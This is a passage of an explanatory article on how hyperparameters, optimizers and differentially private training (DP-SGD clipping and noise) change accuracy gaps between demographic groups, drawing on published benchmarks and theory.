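There is less evidence from photographs of people. Barsbey and colleagues trained a Swin Transformer, a larger image network already trained on other photographs, to recognise gender in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which hair colour is a misleading clue. Accuracy in the worst group ranged from 40.9% to 48.2% and was higher at high learning rates. The 7-point improvement is useful, but even the best result was below the 50% expected from guessing randomly between two labels.

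Longer training did not make up for a low learning rate. When the researchers continued until the training loss was below 0.00001, test accuracy hardly changed at either a low or a high rate. The benefit came from a high rate near the start of training. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, they lowered the rate from 0.1 to 0.001 and varied how many steps the reduction took. A reduction over 1,000 steps, which is only two passes through the data at a batch size of 100, gave almost all the benefit of the high rate.

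### Why confident mistakes could help

Barsbey and colleagues explain the effect by noting that networks learn simple features before complex ones at any learning rate. Early in training, a network therefore correctly classifies the examples that follow the spurious correlation and misclassifies those that conflict with it. A high learning rate also makes the network's weights and output scores grow quickly, and larger scores mean more confident answers. Under cross-entropy, the negative-logarithm loss described earlier, a few confident mistakes can then make up most of a batch's loss.

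As a network scores its preferred labels higher, a single mistake can come to account for most of a batch's loss. Suppose a batch has 40 examples with two possible labels, and the network gets 39 right but misclassifies one that conflicts with the rest. If it scores its preferred label higher than the other by m on every example, the loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ) for each correct answer and ln(1 + eᵐ) for the mistake. With m = 1, the 39 correct answers have a total loss of 12.2 and the mistake has a loss of 1.3, about 10% of the batch's total. With m = 5, the correct answers total 0.26 and the mistake 5.0, which is 95%. The conflicting example then largely determines the next step, as if the developer had found it and given it extra weight.

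According to this explanation, the resulting large updates break up the parts of the network that rely on the spurious feature. At a low learning rate, the network can keep those parts and memorise the exceptions one by one. Both networks reach perfect accuracy on the training data, but only the one trained at a high learning rate works on new conflicting examples.

The supporting evidence is that, in runs of ResNet18, test performance had a strong positive correlation with the peak share of a batch's loss that came from conflicting examples. But both depend on the learning rate, so they could move together even if one did not cause the other. A more direct test would enlarge the output scores while keeping the learning rate fixed.

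Another explanation is the randomness of small batches. *On the Role of Implicit Regularization of Stochastic Gradient Descent* proves that SGD suppresses linear models' reliance on spurious features, and attributes this to a side effect that grows with larger learning rates and smaller batches. Ordinary gradient descent, which uses the whole dataset at every step, did not reduce this reliance and sometimes increased it. Experiments with deep networks gave similar results.

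Conflicting examples are spread less evenly across small batches than large ones. If they make up 2.5% of the data, about two-thirds of batches of 16 contain none, and in the others they make up at least 6% of the batch. Almost every batch of 256 contains some, at a share close to 2.5%. If confident mistakes fully explained the benefit of a high learning rate, gradient descent on the full dataset should benefit too, because the conflicting examples would dominate that loss as well. Both explanations may be partly right. If uneven batches do contribute, a team that enlarges its batches to use more hardware may lose some protection against spurious features unless it also raises the learning rate.

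Other settings could achieve much of the same improvement. For ResNet18 on Colored MNIST, Barsbey and colleagues got a best accuracy of 92.2% by varying the learning rate, 91.2% by varying momentum (which carries part of each step over into the next) and 90.3% by varying the batch size. High learning rates also made the networks easier to prune. The researchers removed between 10% and 90% of the parameters in nine stages and measured the average share of its accuracy that the network kept. This share ranged from 26% to 80% when they varied the learning rate, but reached at most 66% when they varied the batch size. A developer who plans to compress a model later therefore has a second reason to try high learning rates.

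It is less clear how much of this applies to demographic groups. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, warn against judging fairness methods by datasets built around a spurious correlation. Many methods in their benchmark improved both accuracy and fairness on Waterbirds, where the background misleads a network about the type of bird, but doing so was much harder on photographs of people. They suspect gaps between social groups are subtler and harder to remove. The large effects in the table above come from datasets with such built-in correlations, so a developer should not expect gains of 20 points on real users.

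### Optimizers and batch sizes compared on seven datasets

The same benchmark gives the best available comparison of optimizers by group. Tan and colleagues used seven image datasets: four of people, two of skin conditions, and Waterbirds. They started from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and trained it for up to 100 passes through the data. They compared SGD with three adaptive optimizers, Adam, AdamW and Adagrad, which scale each parameter's step according to the size of its past gradients.

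The table gives the gap between two groups, in percentage points. For the two skin datasets, HAM10000 and Fitz17k, the gap is in AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random malignant case above a random benign one.

| Dataset (groups) | SGD | Adam | AdamW | Adagrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (gender) | **6.76** | 7.89 | 7.67 | 7.33 |
| UTKFace (race) | 3.30 | **2.26** | 2.72 | 3.59 |
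| FairFace (gender) | 1.86 | 0.87 | **0.64** | 1.50 |
| Facet (gender) | 4.31 | **4.23** | 6.80 | 6.02 |
| HAM10000 (age) | 4.11 | 4.53 | **3.40** | 5.27 |
| Fitz17k (skin type) | 2.92 | 2.34 | **2.11** | 3.51 |
| Waterbirds | 3.57 | 2.87 | 1.68 | **1.35** |

Each optimizer has the narrowest gap on at least one dataset, so a developer cannot pick the fairest one in advance. On HAM10000 the differences are small enough that the ranking could be chance, since each optimizer had only a handful of runs and the standard deviation between runs was 1.1 to 3.2 points. On CelebA the standard deviation was about 0.3 points, so the 1.1-point difference between SGD and Adam is convincing.

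A narrower gap did not always mean a better result for the worse-off group. On Fitz17k, Adagrad had the widest gap between skin-type groups, but its AUC in the worse-off group was 90.4, compared with 88.4 under SGD. Adagrad improved results for both groups, with a larger gain for the better-off one, so choosing SGD for its narrower gap would have given both a worse model.

Tan and colleagues also varied the batch size from 32 to 1,024 and the network's depth from 18 to 101 layers. For each of the three choices (optimizer, batch size and depth), they averaged the results for each option and took the standard deviation of those averages as the measure of spread. The optimizer had the largest spread in 23 of 35 combinations of dataset and metric. For the accuracy or AUC gap alone, it had the largest spread on six of the seven datasets. On CelebA its spread was 0.43 points, against 0.09 for batch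 size and 0.18 for depth.

This ranking is somewhat uncertain because differences between seeds inflate all of those spreads. On HAM10000 the three spreads were 0.68, 0.73 and 0.49 points, which are small compared with the variation between single runs. The evidence for the optimizer is strongest on CelebA, where repeated runs agreed closely. Testing optimizers is also practical, because only a few are in common use and trying them all takes little compute.

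Very large batches did hurt the worse-off group on some datasets. When batch size rose from 32 to 1,024 on Fitz17k, that group's AUC fell from 89.5 to 85.5. When it rose from 128 to 1,024 on Waterbirds, the group's accuracy fell from 87.0% to 81.4%. Part of the reason may be that larger batches mean fewer training steps. Fitz17k has roughly 13,600 training images, so 100 passes take about 42,500 steps with batches of 32 but only about 1,400 with batches of 1,024. By the arithmetic at the start of this section, a model trained for fewer steps at the same learning rate learns rare patterns less well. A fair test of batch size would hold the number of steps fixed or retune the learning rate for each size.

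### The argument for adaptive optimizers

*Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* was the first systematic comparison of how optimizers perform when the test data differ from the training data. Kolahdouzi, Gunes and Etemad (2025) make the strongest claim about groups, arguing mathematically in *Some Optimizers are More Equal* that adaptive optimizers tend to be fairer than SGD.

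Their reasoning fits the two-pattern model. RMSProp, the adaptive optimizer that they analyse most closely, keeps a running average v of each parameter's squared gradient and divides the step by its square root:

θ ← θ − η · g / √v

Suppose the gradient is 0.95 for the common pattern's parameter and 0.05 for the rare one's. SGD moves the first parameter 19 times as far as the second. RMSProp divides each gradient by √v. If the gradients stay roughly constant, √v is close to 0.95 for the first parameter and 0.05 for the second, so both move by about the learning rate η. This division also explains Adam's progress on rare classes in the experiments by Kunstner and colleagues.

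In *Some Optimizers are More Equal*, Kolahdouzi and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this rescaling shrinks the difference between the updates two subgroups would produce. They also prove that the largest possible increase in the demographic parity gap from a single step is no greater with an adaptive method than with SGD. In a simplified setting that they could solve mathematically, RMSProp was more likely than SGD to settle on a fairer solution, particularly when one group was much smaller than the other.

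A guarantee about the worst case in one step does not determine which model is fairer after thousands of steps. Adaptive optimizers also rescale each parameter's gradient as a whole, which leaves each group's share of that gradient unchanged. If two groups depend on the same parameter and the majority supplies 95% of its gradient, the majority still has 95% of the influence after the gradient is divided by √v. Adaptive optimizers should therefore help the minority most when it relies on features that the majority does not use.

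The benchmark by Tan and colleagues offers a partial check, although it did not include RMSProp. An adaptive optimizer had the narrowest gap on six of seven datasets, but three of the four optimizers were adaptive, so about five would be expected even if the optimizers did not differ. In a direct comparison with SGD, Adam and AdamW each had the narrower gap on five datasets and Adagrad on only two. Five out of seven would often happen by chance. On demographic parity, the measure in the theorem about single steps, Adam beat SGD on four of seven. These results give a developer good reason to include Adam or AdamW in a comparison, but little reason to adopt either without also testing SGD.

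### Training length and weight decay

There is less direct evidence on early stopping. Tan and colleagues ended every run when the validation results had not improved for ten passes, but did not compare this with training to the end. In the two earlier examples, stopping early would have left a large gap in a face recognition network but reduced gender bias in the language model Pythia-6.9b. Once a network has fitted its training data, further training seems to change little, as Barsbey and colleagues found with spurious correlations.

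The risk is therefore greatest when training ends while some group is still improving. A developer can check for this by plotting each group's validation loss and saving the model at several points. If a small group's loss is still falling after the average has levelled off, it is too early to stop. If a small group's loss has begun to rise while the average is still falling, an earlier saved version may serve that group better.

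Weight decay, in its usual L2 form, pulls each of a network's weights towards zero during training, in proportion to the weight's size. Compared with no decay, L2 changed the gap by less than 0.3 points on four of the seven datasets in the benchmark. The gap changed most on Waterbirds, where it narrowed by 1.1 points, and on HAM10000, where it widened by 0.7 points, but both changes were within the normal variation between runs.

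L1 did more damage. On Fitz17k, it cut the overall AUC from 89.7 to 82.3 and widened the gap between skin types from 2.9 points to 4.7. On Waterbirds, it narrowed the gap from 2.9 points to 1.3, but only because accuracy fell more in the better-off group than in the worse-off group, where it dropped from 84.2% to 76.8%.

Weight decay can matter more when the data contain a strong spurious correlation. In the Colored MNIST experiments, accuracy ranged from 71.7% to 89.7% depending on the strength of L2 regularization, and combining it with a high learning rate raised the best result to 94.3%. Those networks started from random weights and trained on images whose colour predicted the label 97.5% of the time, whereas the benchmark's networks started with features learned from ImageNet. It is probably worth testing a wider range of weight decay values when a developer trains from scratch or knows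 that the data contain a spurious correlation.

### Searching for settings with a fairness criterion

Because the best settings depend on the dataset, a developer has to search for them. Most developers already do this for overall accuracy. A search that also takes groups into account costs little more, since it trains the same models and only adds measurements:

1. Choose the groups, the measure of fairness and the lowest acceptable accuracy before looking at any results.
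2. Draw many combinations of learning rate, optimizer, weight decay and other settings, and train a model with each.
3. Record every group's accuracy on a validation set that took no part in training.
4. Discard models that fall below the accuracy limit, and any model that another one beats in every group.
5. Pick a few finalists by the rule chosen in advance, and train each again with new seeds.
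6. Measure the winner once on test data that played no part in the search.

Tan and colleagues ran 100 to 200 trials for each combination of method and dataset, with learning rates between 0.00001 and 0.01. To choose among ordinary models they took the best accuracy that any model reached in each group, and selected the model closest to that ideal point:

distance = √((best₁ − acc₁)² + (best₂ − acc₂)²)

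Suppose three models have majority and minority group accuracies of 94% and 84%, 93% and 88%, and 90% and 89%. The ideal point combines the best accuracy for each group, 94% and 89%, and the models' distances from it are 5, 1.4 and 4 points. The rule selects the second model because it is closest. If the majority makes up 90% of users, the first model's overall accuracy is half a point higher than the second's, but its accuracy for the minority is 4 points lower.

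In the benchmark the gains were smaller than in this example. On HAM10000, the distance rule reduced the gap from 5.3 points to 4.1 and raised AUC in the worse-off group from 83.6 to 84.7. On Facet, it reduced the gap from 4.9 points to 4.3 but lowered overall accuracy by 0.35 points. On FairFace and Waterbirds, both rules gave the same results. A fairness criterion can only be used to select among the models the search produced, and sometimes the most accurate one is already the best for both groups.

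The same search also provides a better baseline for judging methods designed to reduce bias. Tan and colleagues found that many of these methods did not reliably beat an ordinary model with well-chosen settings. If researchers tune their new method but leave the baseline at its default settings, they may credit the method with an improvement that came from tuning.

### Choosing the luckiest model by mistake

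A search over many models can overfit to a small validation group. In the earlier example of a minority with 200 test items, the scores of equally good models varied by chance with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points. The best of 200 such models would on average score about 2.75 standard deviations, or 4.3 points, above its true level. It would appear clearly better for the minority although all the models were equally good. With 2,000 minority items and the same proportion of uncertain answers, its score would be too high by about 1.4 points.

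Tan and colleagues tested whether bias-reduction models selected on validation data had the same kind of effect on test data. They sorted each model by whether it improved on the tuned baseline for both groups, helped the worse-off group at the other's expense, or harmed both. The model fell into the same category on the test data in only about half of roughly 90 combinations of method and dataset.

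DFR retrains only the last layer of a trained network on a small set with equal numbers from each group. It improved results for both groups on all seven datasets in validation, but on only two in testing. RandAugment, which randomly rotates, shifts and otherwise alters the training images, improved results for both groups on all seven datasets in both validation and testing. This suggests that a method that depends on a small balanced sample needs a particularly careful final test.

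The fifth and sixth steps of the search guard against this. Retraining the finalists with new seeds removes luck from a single run, and testing them on fresh data removes luck from the particular people in the validation set. If the minority group is too small to split between validation and testing, the developer can try fewer combinations, which also reduces the exaggeration. The best of ten equally good models would score only about 1.5 standard deviations too high.

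### Predicting fairness from the settings

Training hundreds of models takes a lot of computation, so it would help to know which settings are likely to be unfair before using them. Robles Herrera, Monjezi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Fairness of ML Software Configurations*, tried to predict this for five older kinds of model: decision trees, random forests, logistic regression, support vector machines and discriminant analysis. They tested 30 combinations of model, dataset and group, using four standard datasets on income, reoffending, credit and bank marketing, with groups defined by sex, race or age.

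For each combination, a search program spent four hours trying out settings and recorded the average-odds gap of every resulting model. Robles Herrera and colleagues then trained a second model to predict the gap from the settings, using 80% of the records, and tested it on the rest. They scored the predictions by

R² = 1 − Σ(actual gap − predicted gap)² / Σ(actual gap − average gap)²

A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. The best predictor, a collection of regression trees, scored above 0.95 in 12 of the 30 combinations, above 0.8 in 22, and below 0.5 in only two.

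In these records, the settings also mattered much more for some kinds of model than for others. For support vector machines on the income data, the standard deviation of the gap between men and women across settings was 83% of the average gap. For random forests on the reoffending data, the equivalent figure was below 5%, so a search for better settings would have achieved very little. The program searched for both very fair and very unfair settings, so these figures overstate the variation a developer would see when choosing settings in the usual way.

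Robles Herrera and colleagues found that prediction worked much less well when they trained the predictor on results from one year of American census data and applied it to another. With data from 2014 and 2015, the regression trees scored above 0.95 in 4 of 20 cases and did no better than guessing the average in 8. When the years were three or four apart, they failed in 12 of 20. When predicting results for decision trees, the regression trees had scored at least 0.84 within a single year, but they failed in every comparison between years.

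When people were grouped by sex, predictions for logistic regression remained accurate, scoring 0.98 after one year and 0.96 after four. When they were grouped by race, predictions for the same kind of model scored 0.62 after one year and were no better than the average after four. A developer can therefore use such a predictor to skip unpromising settings during a search on one dataset, but has to repeat the measurements when new data arrive. The five kinds of model did not include neural networks, so it is unknown whether the predictor would work for them.

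## How differentially private training shifts errors between groups

A trained model can reveal details of its training examples. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) cites an attack that recovered images of faces from a facial recognition system. A developer who trains on medical records or private messages may therefore want to limit what the model can reveal about any one person. Differential privacy sets such a limit, but DP-SGD, the usual way to achieve it, tends to reduce accuracy more for some groups than for others.

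### What the guarantee limits

Take two training sets that are identical except that one contains a particular person's record and the other doesn't. Training is random, so each dataset could produce many different models. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets d and d′ and every set S of possible models,

Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ.

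S might be all the models that recognise this person's face. Suppose training without the person's record has a 1% chance of producing such a model, and δ is negligible. With the record, the chance is at most 2.7% if ε is 1, 20% if ε is 3, and 99% if ε is 5. δ allows for a small probability that the stricter limit fails, and developers usually set it below 1/n for a dataset of n examples. The guarantee covers one record, so it is weaker for a person who contributed several.

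The definition also limits memorisation in Feldman's sense, the difference that one example makes to the chance of labelling it correctly. Applying the inequality to both correct and wrong answers gives a maximum memorisation of

(e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1),

again ignoring δ. At ε = 1.1 the maximum is one half, the limit that widened the gap by 2 points in Feldman's calculation for two hypothetical groups. But most of the experiments described below used an ε between 2.6 and 9, which would allow memorisation of 0.86 or more. The large losses in those experiments must therefore come mostly from the way DP-SGD achieves the guarantee, and much less from the guarantee itself.

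### DP-SGD step by step

Abadi and colleagues' version of DP-SGD repeats five steps:

1. Draw a random batch by including each of the N training examples with probability L/N, so that the batch contains L examples on average.
2. Compute a separate gradient gᵢ for each example in the batch.
3. Clip the gradients: scale down any that is longer than a limit C until its length is exactly C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add random noise to every entry of the sum. The noise has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σC.
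5. Divide by L and move the parameters against the result.

As a formula, with ‖gᵢ‖ for the length of a gradient and η for the learning rate,

clip(gᵢ) = gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C)

θ ← θ − (η/L) · [Σ clip(gᵢ) + noise].

Differentially private training clips each example's gradient before adding noise because no fixed amount of noise can hide an example whose influence is unlimited. After clipping, one example can change the sum of the gradients by at most C, the clipping limit, so noise proportional to C can hide that change.

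Each step uses up part of the privacy budget, and a procedure known as a privacy accountant keeps the total. For 10,000 steps with batches of 1% of the data, σ = 4 and δ = 0.00001, the accountant that Abadi and colleagues introduced gives an ε of 1.26. The best earlier method of accounting gave 9.34 for the same training run. They also proved that a sufficient amount of noise is

σ = c · (L/N) · √(T · ln(1/δ)) / ε,

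where T is the number of steps and c is a constant. Halving ε doubles this amount, and so does taking four times as many steps. In ordinary training, a developer can give the model more time to learn rare patterns at no cost but computation. In private training with a fixed ε, extra steps mean more noise in every step.

### What happens to a minority in one batch

Suppose a batch has 256 examples, with a clipping limit of 1 and a noise level σ of 0.8. Three of the examples belong to a minority group that the model still predicts poorly, so their gradients are large.

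| | Minority | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 3 | 253 |
| Length of each gradient | 12 | 2 |
| Total length before clipping | 36 | 506 |
| Share before clipping | 6.6% | 93.4% |
| Total length after clipping | 3 | 253 |
| Share after clipping | 1.2% | 98.8% |

The totals are sums of gradient lengths, which is accurate only if the gradients all point the same way. Real gradients partly cancel, so the percentages are only illustrative. In this example, the minority's share of the influence before clipping was more than five times its share of the examples, because the model's errors on it were large. Clipping reduced its influence to match its share of the examples.

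Barsbey and colleagues argue that high learning rates help against spurious correlations because a few confident mistakes dominate a batch and force the network to change. Clipping caps the gradients from those mistakes, so it should weaken this effect.

The noise has a standard deviation of 0.8 in every direction. The minority's summed gradient has a length of at most 3, so the noise along its direction is typically about a quarter as large as the signal. For the majority, the noise is 0.3% of the signal. If the three minority gradients are at right angles to one another, their sum has a length of 1.7, and the noise is nearly half as large as the signal.

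Random noise partly averages out over many training steps. If 100 steps all push the model the same way, the signal grows a hundredfold and the noise only tenfold. This helps both the majority and the minority, but the minority starts with far less signal. NIST, the American standards agency, made the same point about small groups when it presented its draft privacy guidelines in 2023, and listed systemic bias among the hazards of differential privacy.

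### Faces, tweets, species and Reddit posts

Bagdasaryan et al. (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, were the first to show that differentially private training reduces a neural network's accuracy more for some groups than for others. They compared ordinary and private training on four kinds of data.

One gender-recognition experiment used 29,500 training images of lighter-skinned faces and 500 of darker-skinned faces. Private training reduced accuracy more on the darker-skinned faces. However, the 5,000 test images had the same proportions, so only about 83 showed darker-skinned people. The two groups' photos also came from different collections, which may account for part of the result.

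Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's experiment on age recognition avoids the second problem, because all 60,000 training images came from one collection. They divided people into 72 groups by age, gender and skin colour. The private network tended to be less accurate on the smaller groups, and accuracy dropped most for groups on which the ordinary network was already less accurate.

The third task was to classify tweets as positive or negative, using 60,000 tweets in Standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English. At ε values of 3.87 and 8.99, the private models classified the standard tweets almost perfectly, but lost much more accuracy than the ordinary model on the African-American English tweets. To make training faster, the researchers had added an emoji indicating both the sentiment and the variety of English to 90% of the tweets. Each of the two emojis for African-American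 English therefore appeared in only about 450 tweets. The result shows that private training makes a rare clue hard to learn, but it is weaker evidence about how well such models process a dialect.

For species recognition, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used 60,000 photographs from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife images, in eight broad classes. The largest class, birds, had 20,574 images and the smallest, ray-finned fishes, had 1,119. At ε = 4.67, the private network almost matched the ordinary one on the large classes and did significantly worse on the small ones. Both networks did well on reptiles, however, despite having relatively few images of them. Private training took about four days, so the researchers completed it with only one set of hyperparameters.

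The last experiment used federated learning, in which each participant trains a copy of the model on their own data and sends back only the changes to the model. The model was trained to predict the next word in posts by 80,000 Reddit users. The private version clipped each user's changes instead of each example's gradient. Its ε was higher than in the other experiments, so its privacy guarantee was weaker.

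Overall accuracy was about 18% with or without privacy, but the errors affected different users. The private model did worse than the non-private one for users with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words, about equally well for those with large vocabularies, and much better for those with extremely small vocabularies. Many posts by this last group consisted of emojis and symbols, which the researchers had replaced with a single placeholder, so a model that favours the most common words predicted them easily.

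### Clipping and noise, separately and together

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used the MNIST digits to separate the effects of clipping and noise, the two parts of DP-SGD. They cut the training images of the digit 8 from 5,851 to 500 and did not change the other digits. Training for 60 epochs with batches of 256, a clipping limit of 1 and noise of σ = 0.8 gave an ε of 6.23.

| Training | Accuracy on 8s | Length of the average gradient for 8s |
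|---|---|---|
| No clipping or noise | 97% | 12 at first, below 1 after 10 epochs |
| Clipping only | 93% | 116 at first, below 20 after 50 epochs |
| Noise only | 93% | high at first, then a quick fall |
| Clipping and noise | 77% | up to 170, still 110 after 60 epochs |

Accuracy on the digit 2, which had its full set of examples, fell only from 99% to 98% under full DP-SGD.

Accuracy on the 8s fell by 20 points, more than the 8 points expected if the effects of clipping and noise simply added up. The gradients for 8s are long enough to outweigh the noise when they aren't clipped, and when they are clipped but no noise is added, there is nothing to obscure them. With both, an example whose gradient has a length of 110 contributes at most 1 to the sum, compared with noise of 0.8. Training for longer used more of the privacy budget without closing the gap, while larger batches narrowed the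 gap but raised ε.

The size of the loss depends heavily on the settings. Xu, Du and Wu (2020), in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy*, repeated the experiment with a learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.05, keeping the batch size, clipping limit, noise level and number of epochs the same. Accuracy on 8s fell by 68 points, from 92.9% to 24.9%, while accuracy on 2s fell by 7 points.

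They then raised the clipping limit without changing σ, so that the noise grew in proportion and ε stayed the same.

| Clipping limit | Cost to 8s (points) | Cost to 2s (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.1 | 7.1 |
| 2 | 32.9 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 20.1 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 13.8 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 11.0 | 1.5 |

When most gradients are longer than the clipping limit C, raising C scales up both the clipped gradients and the noise, much as a higher learning rate would. A limit of 5 with a learning rate of 0.01 is therefore roughly equivalent to a limit of 1 with a learning rate of 0.05. Accuracy on 8s was fairly similar in the two cases, at 82% with the first settings and 77% with the second.

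Most of the 68-point loss therefore came from steps that were too small for the length of training. As with a low learning rate in ordinary training, accuracy had time to recover on the common digits but not on the rare one. The 11-point loss at the highest limit is a better estimate of the effect of privacy itself on the 8s, and it is still about seven times the loss for 2s.

### When the larger group loses more

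The smaller group does not always lose more accuracy. Xu and colleagues also trained logistic regression models to predict income from two census datasets, the American Adult dataset and a Dutch one. Their values of ε ranged from 2.7 to 4.0.

| Data | Number of men / women | Ordinary accuracy, men / women | Cost in points, men / women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, original | 30,527 / 14,695 | 76.1% / 91.2% | 7.4 / 2.8 |
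| Adult, balanced | 14,000 / 14,000 | 74.8% / 89.9% | 5.4 / 1.9 |
| Dutch, original | 30,273 / 30,147 | 80.1% / 77.4% | 15.3 / 4.7 |
| Dutch, fewer women | 30,000 / 10,000 | 83.4% / 70.6% | 8.6 / 24.0 |

In the original Adult data, which had twice as many men as women, private training reduced accuracy more than twice as much for men as for women. The original Dutch data had almost equal numbers of men and women. There, the ordinary model was more accurate for men, but the privately trained model was 8 points less accurate for men than for women. Group size still mattered, since accuracy fell almost three times as much for women as for men when Xu and colleagues kept only 10,000 of the Dutch women.

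The Adult result probably arose because the private model learned little beyond the most common answer, a low income, which is wrong more often for men. About 69% of the men and 89% of the women in those records earn $50,000 or less, so a model that predicted a low income for everyone would be about 69% accurate for men and 89% accurate for women. The private model's accuracy was 68.7% for men and 88.4% for women. The Reddit model's preference for popular words is a milder form of the same problem. When a private model defaults to common answers, the group that least often fits them loses the most accuracy, whatever its size.

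Xu and colleagues themselves point to the length of the gradients. For a group k with bₖ examples in the batch, they bound the average error that privacy adds to the group's gradient in one step:

error(k) ≤ C/(bₖ·ε) + (1/bₖ) · Σ max(0, ‖gᵢ‖ − C)

Here ε is the budget for that step, and the formula assumes a slightly different kind of noise from DP-SGD's. The first term comes from the noise, which affects a group with fewer examples more. The second is the average length that clipping removes from the group's gradients. In the batch of 256, the first term is 84 times as large for the minority as for the majority, and the second is 11 for the minority and 1 for the majority. A large group with long gradients has a small first term but a large second one, so it can lose more than a small group.

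Long gradients may result from poor learning as well as cause it. On Adult, the average gradient length in the last epoch of private training was 0.41 for men and 0.12 for women, compared with 0.08 for men and 0.11 for women in the last epoch of ordinary training. A developer who used gradient lengths from the finished ordinary model to predict which group would lose more under private training would have wrongly picked women.

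### How often the accuracy gap widens

*Private and Fair Machine Learning* retested whether private training widens accuracy gaps between groups, using six datasets at ε = 5. Its first comparison used the hyperparameters that worked best for ordinary training and changed only the clipping limit for the private networks. The gap widened significantly on Adult, COMPAS, the CelebA portraits and MNIST with few 8s. It did not widen significantly between men and women taking the American bar exam, or between people with and without vision difficulties in employment predictions, although the latter two groups differ greatly in size.

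Whether private training widened the gap also depended on the metric. On the employment data, it did widen the gap in AUC. On Adult, it widened the accuracy gap but not the AUC gap. A private model can still rank men and women almost as well as before, keeping its AUC, while its yes-or-no predictions become less accurate for one group.

When the researchers tuned the private networks separately, overall accuracy improved on every dataset. Private training had widened the accuracy gap between groups on four datasets. Tuning narrowed the gap on two of these, Adult and COMPAS, but removed the increase completely only on COMPAS. Poor settings therefore explain only part of the unequal loss of accuracy.

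A stronger privacy guarantee does not always widen the accuracy gap between groups. The same review describes earlier experiments in which even loose guarantees widened the gap, while very strict ones could narrow it by making the model's answers more random for everyone.

### Long gradients and steep losses

Several theories try to explain which group will lose most. Tran, Dinh and Fioretto (2021), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization under the Fairness Lens*, split the excessive risk that one step adds for a group into a part due to clipping and a part due to noise:

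clipping term ≈ η · (gₖ·g − gₖ·ḡ) + a correction for curvature

noise term ≈ (η²/2) · Tr(Hₖ) · C²σ²

In the clipping term, gₖ is the group's average gradient, g is the overall average, and ḡ is the overall average after clipping. An ordinary step lowers the group's loss by roughly η·gₖ·g, which is large when both gradients are long and point in similar directions. The clipping term measures how much of this improvement the group misses because of clipping, and it tends to be largest for groups with long gradients.

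In the noise term, σ measures the noise in the averaged gradient. Hₖ is the Hessian, a table of the second derivatives of the group's loss, and its trace Tr(Hₖ) adds up how sharply the loss curves as each parameter changes. Noise pushes a parameter up as often as down, but at the bottom of a valley in the loss, a push in either direction raises the loss, and raises it more if the valley is steeper.

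For a simple linear classifier, Tran and colleagues relate the trace for one example to two quantities, the squared length of its input and

1 − Σ pⱼ²,

where pⱼ is the probability that the model gives to class j. With two classes, this expression is 0.5 if the model gives each a probability of one half, and about 0.02 if it gives one of them 99%. An undecided example is therefore about 25 times as sensitive to noise as a confident one with an input of the same length. Doubling the length of the input quadruples the sensitivity.

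Tran and colleagues also studied a private method that trains normally and then adds noise once, to the finished parameters. This method doesn't clip gradients, but it still harmed some groups more than others, and groups with a larger trace tended to be harmed more. Noise alone can therefore affect groups unequally.

The theory is less useful for predicting the effect of clipping on a small group. Tran and colleagues prove that clipping costs group a more than group b if

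‖gₐ‖ · (pₐ − pₐ²/2) ≥ 5C/2 + ‖g_b‖ · (1 + p_b + p_b²/2),

where pₐ and p_b are now the groups' shares of the data. In the batch of 256, with majority gradients of length 2, the minority's gradients would need a length of about 640 to satisfy this condition. Theirs have a length of 12. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so failing it doesn't show that the minority is safe. The proof also assumes a convex loss, one with a single valley, which neural networks generally don't have.

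The MNIST and Dutch results show that group size can be a main factor, at least indirectly, although Tran and colleagues concluded that it may not be. A group with few examples takes longer to learn, so its gradients stay large while those of other groups shrink.

### The direction of the step

Esipova and colleagues argue that the length of a group's gradients matters less than whether clipping changes the direction of the combined gradient. Suppose that in the batch of 256 the minority's gradients are at right angles to the majority's. Before clipping, the gradients sum to 506 in the majority's direction and 36 in the minority's. Clipping reduces these to 253 and 3. Doubling the learning rate would restore the majority's 506 but raise the minority's 3 only to 6, because the learning rate changes the length of a step but not its direction.

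One experiment separated clipping's effect on the length of training steps from its effect on their direction. The networks were trained on a version of MNIST with few 8s, and no noise was added during training. One network took steps in the original direction but with the length they would have had after clipping, and another took steps in the clipped direction but with their original length.

| Error in each step | Accuracy on 2s | Accuracy on 8s |
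|---|---|---|
| Length only | 99.0% | 93.5% |
| Direction only | 96.8% | 84.1% |

The 8s lost 9.4 points more when the gradient's direction was wrong than when its length was wrong, while the 2s lost only 2.2 points more. Esipova and colleagues argue that errors in direction accumulate because clipping pulls the steps away from the same groups every time, whereas random noise tends to cancel out. Private methods that preserve the gradient's direction reduce the inequality between groups, which supports this explanation.

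Esipova and colleagues also derived a condition for one group to be harmed more than another, based on the angles between the group's gradient and the combined gradient before and after clipping. On Adult, clipping did more harm to one group, but Tran and colleagues' lower bound on the difference was negative at every step and so could not reveal it. The bound based on angles stayed close to the part of the true difference caused by clipping changing the gradient's direction. But it also requires a convex loss and applies only to a single step. Esipova and colleagues acknowledge that the harm from separate steps doesn't add up to the harm in the finished model.

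The two theories differ most clearly on noise. In Tran and colleagues' formula, noise adds to the loss at every step wherever the loss curves upwards. Esipova and colleagues consider noise less important, but they left it out of their comparison of direction and length, so that comparison ranks the two errors caused by clipping without showing whether clipping matters more than noise. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's results suggest that noise matters a great deal once gradients are clipped, because adding it to clipping lowered accuracy on 8s from 93% to 77%. The two accounts are compatible if clipping first turns the step away from the minority and shrinks the minority's contribution, and noise then hides much of what remains.

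### The feature-to-noise ratio

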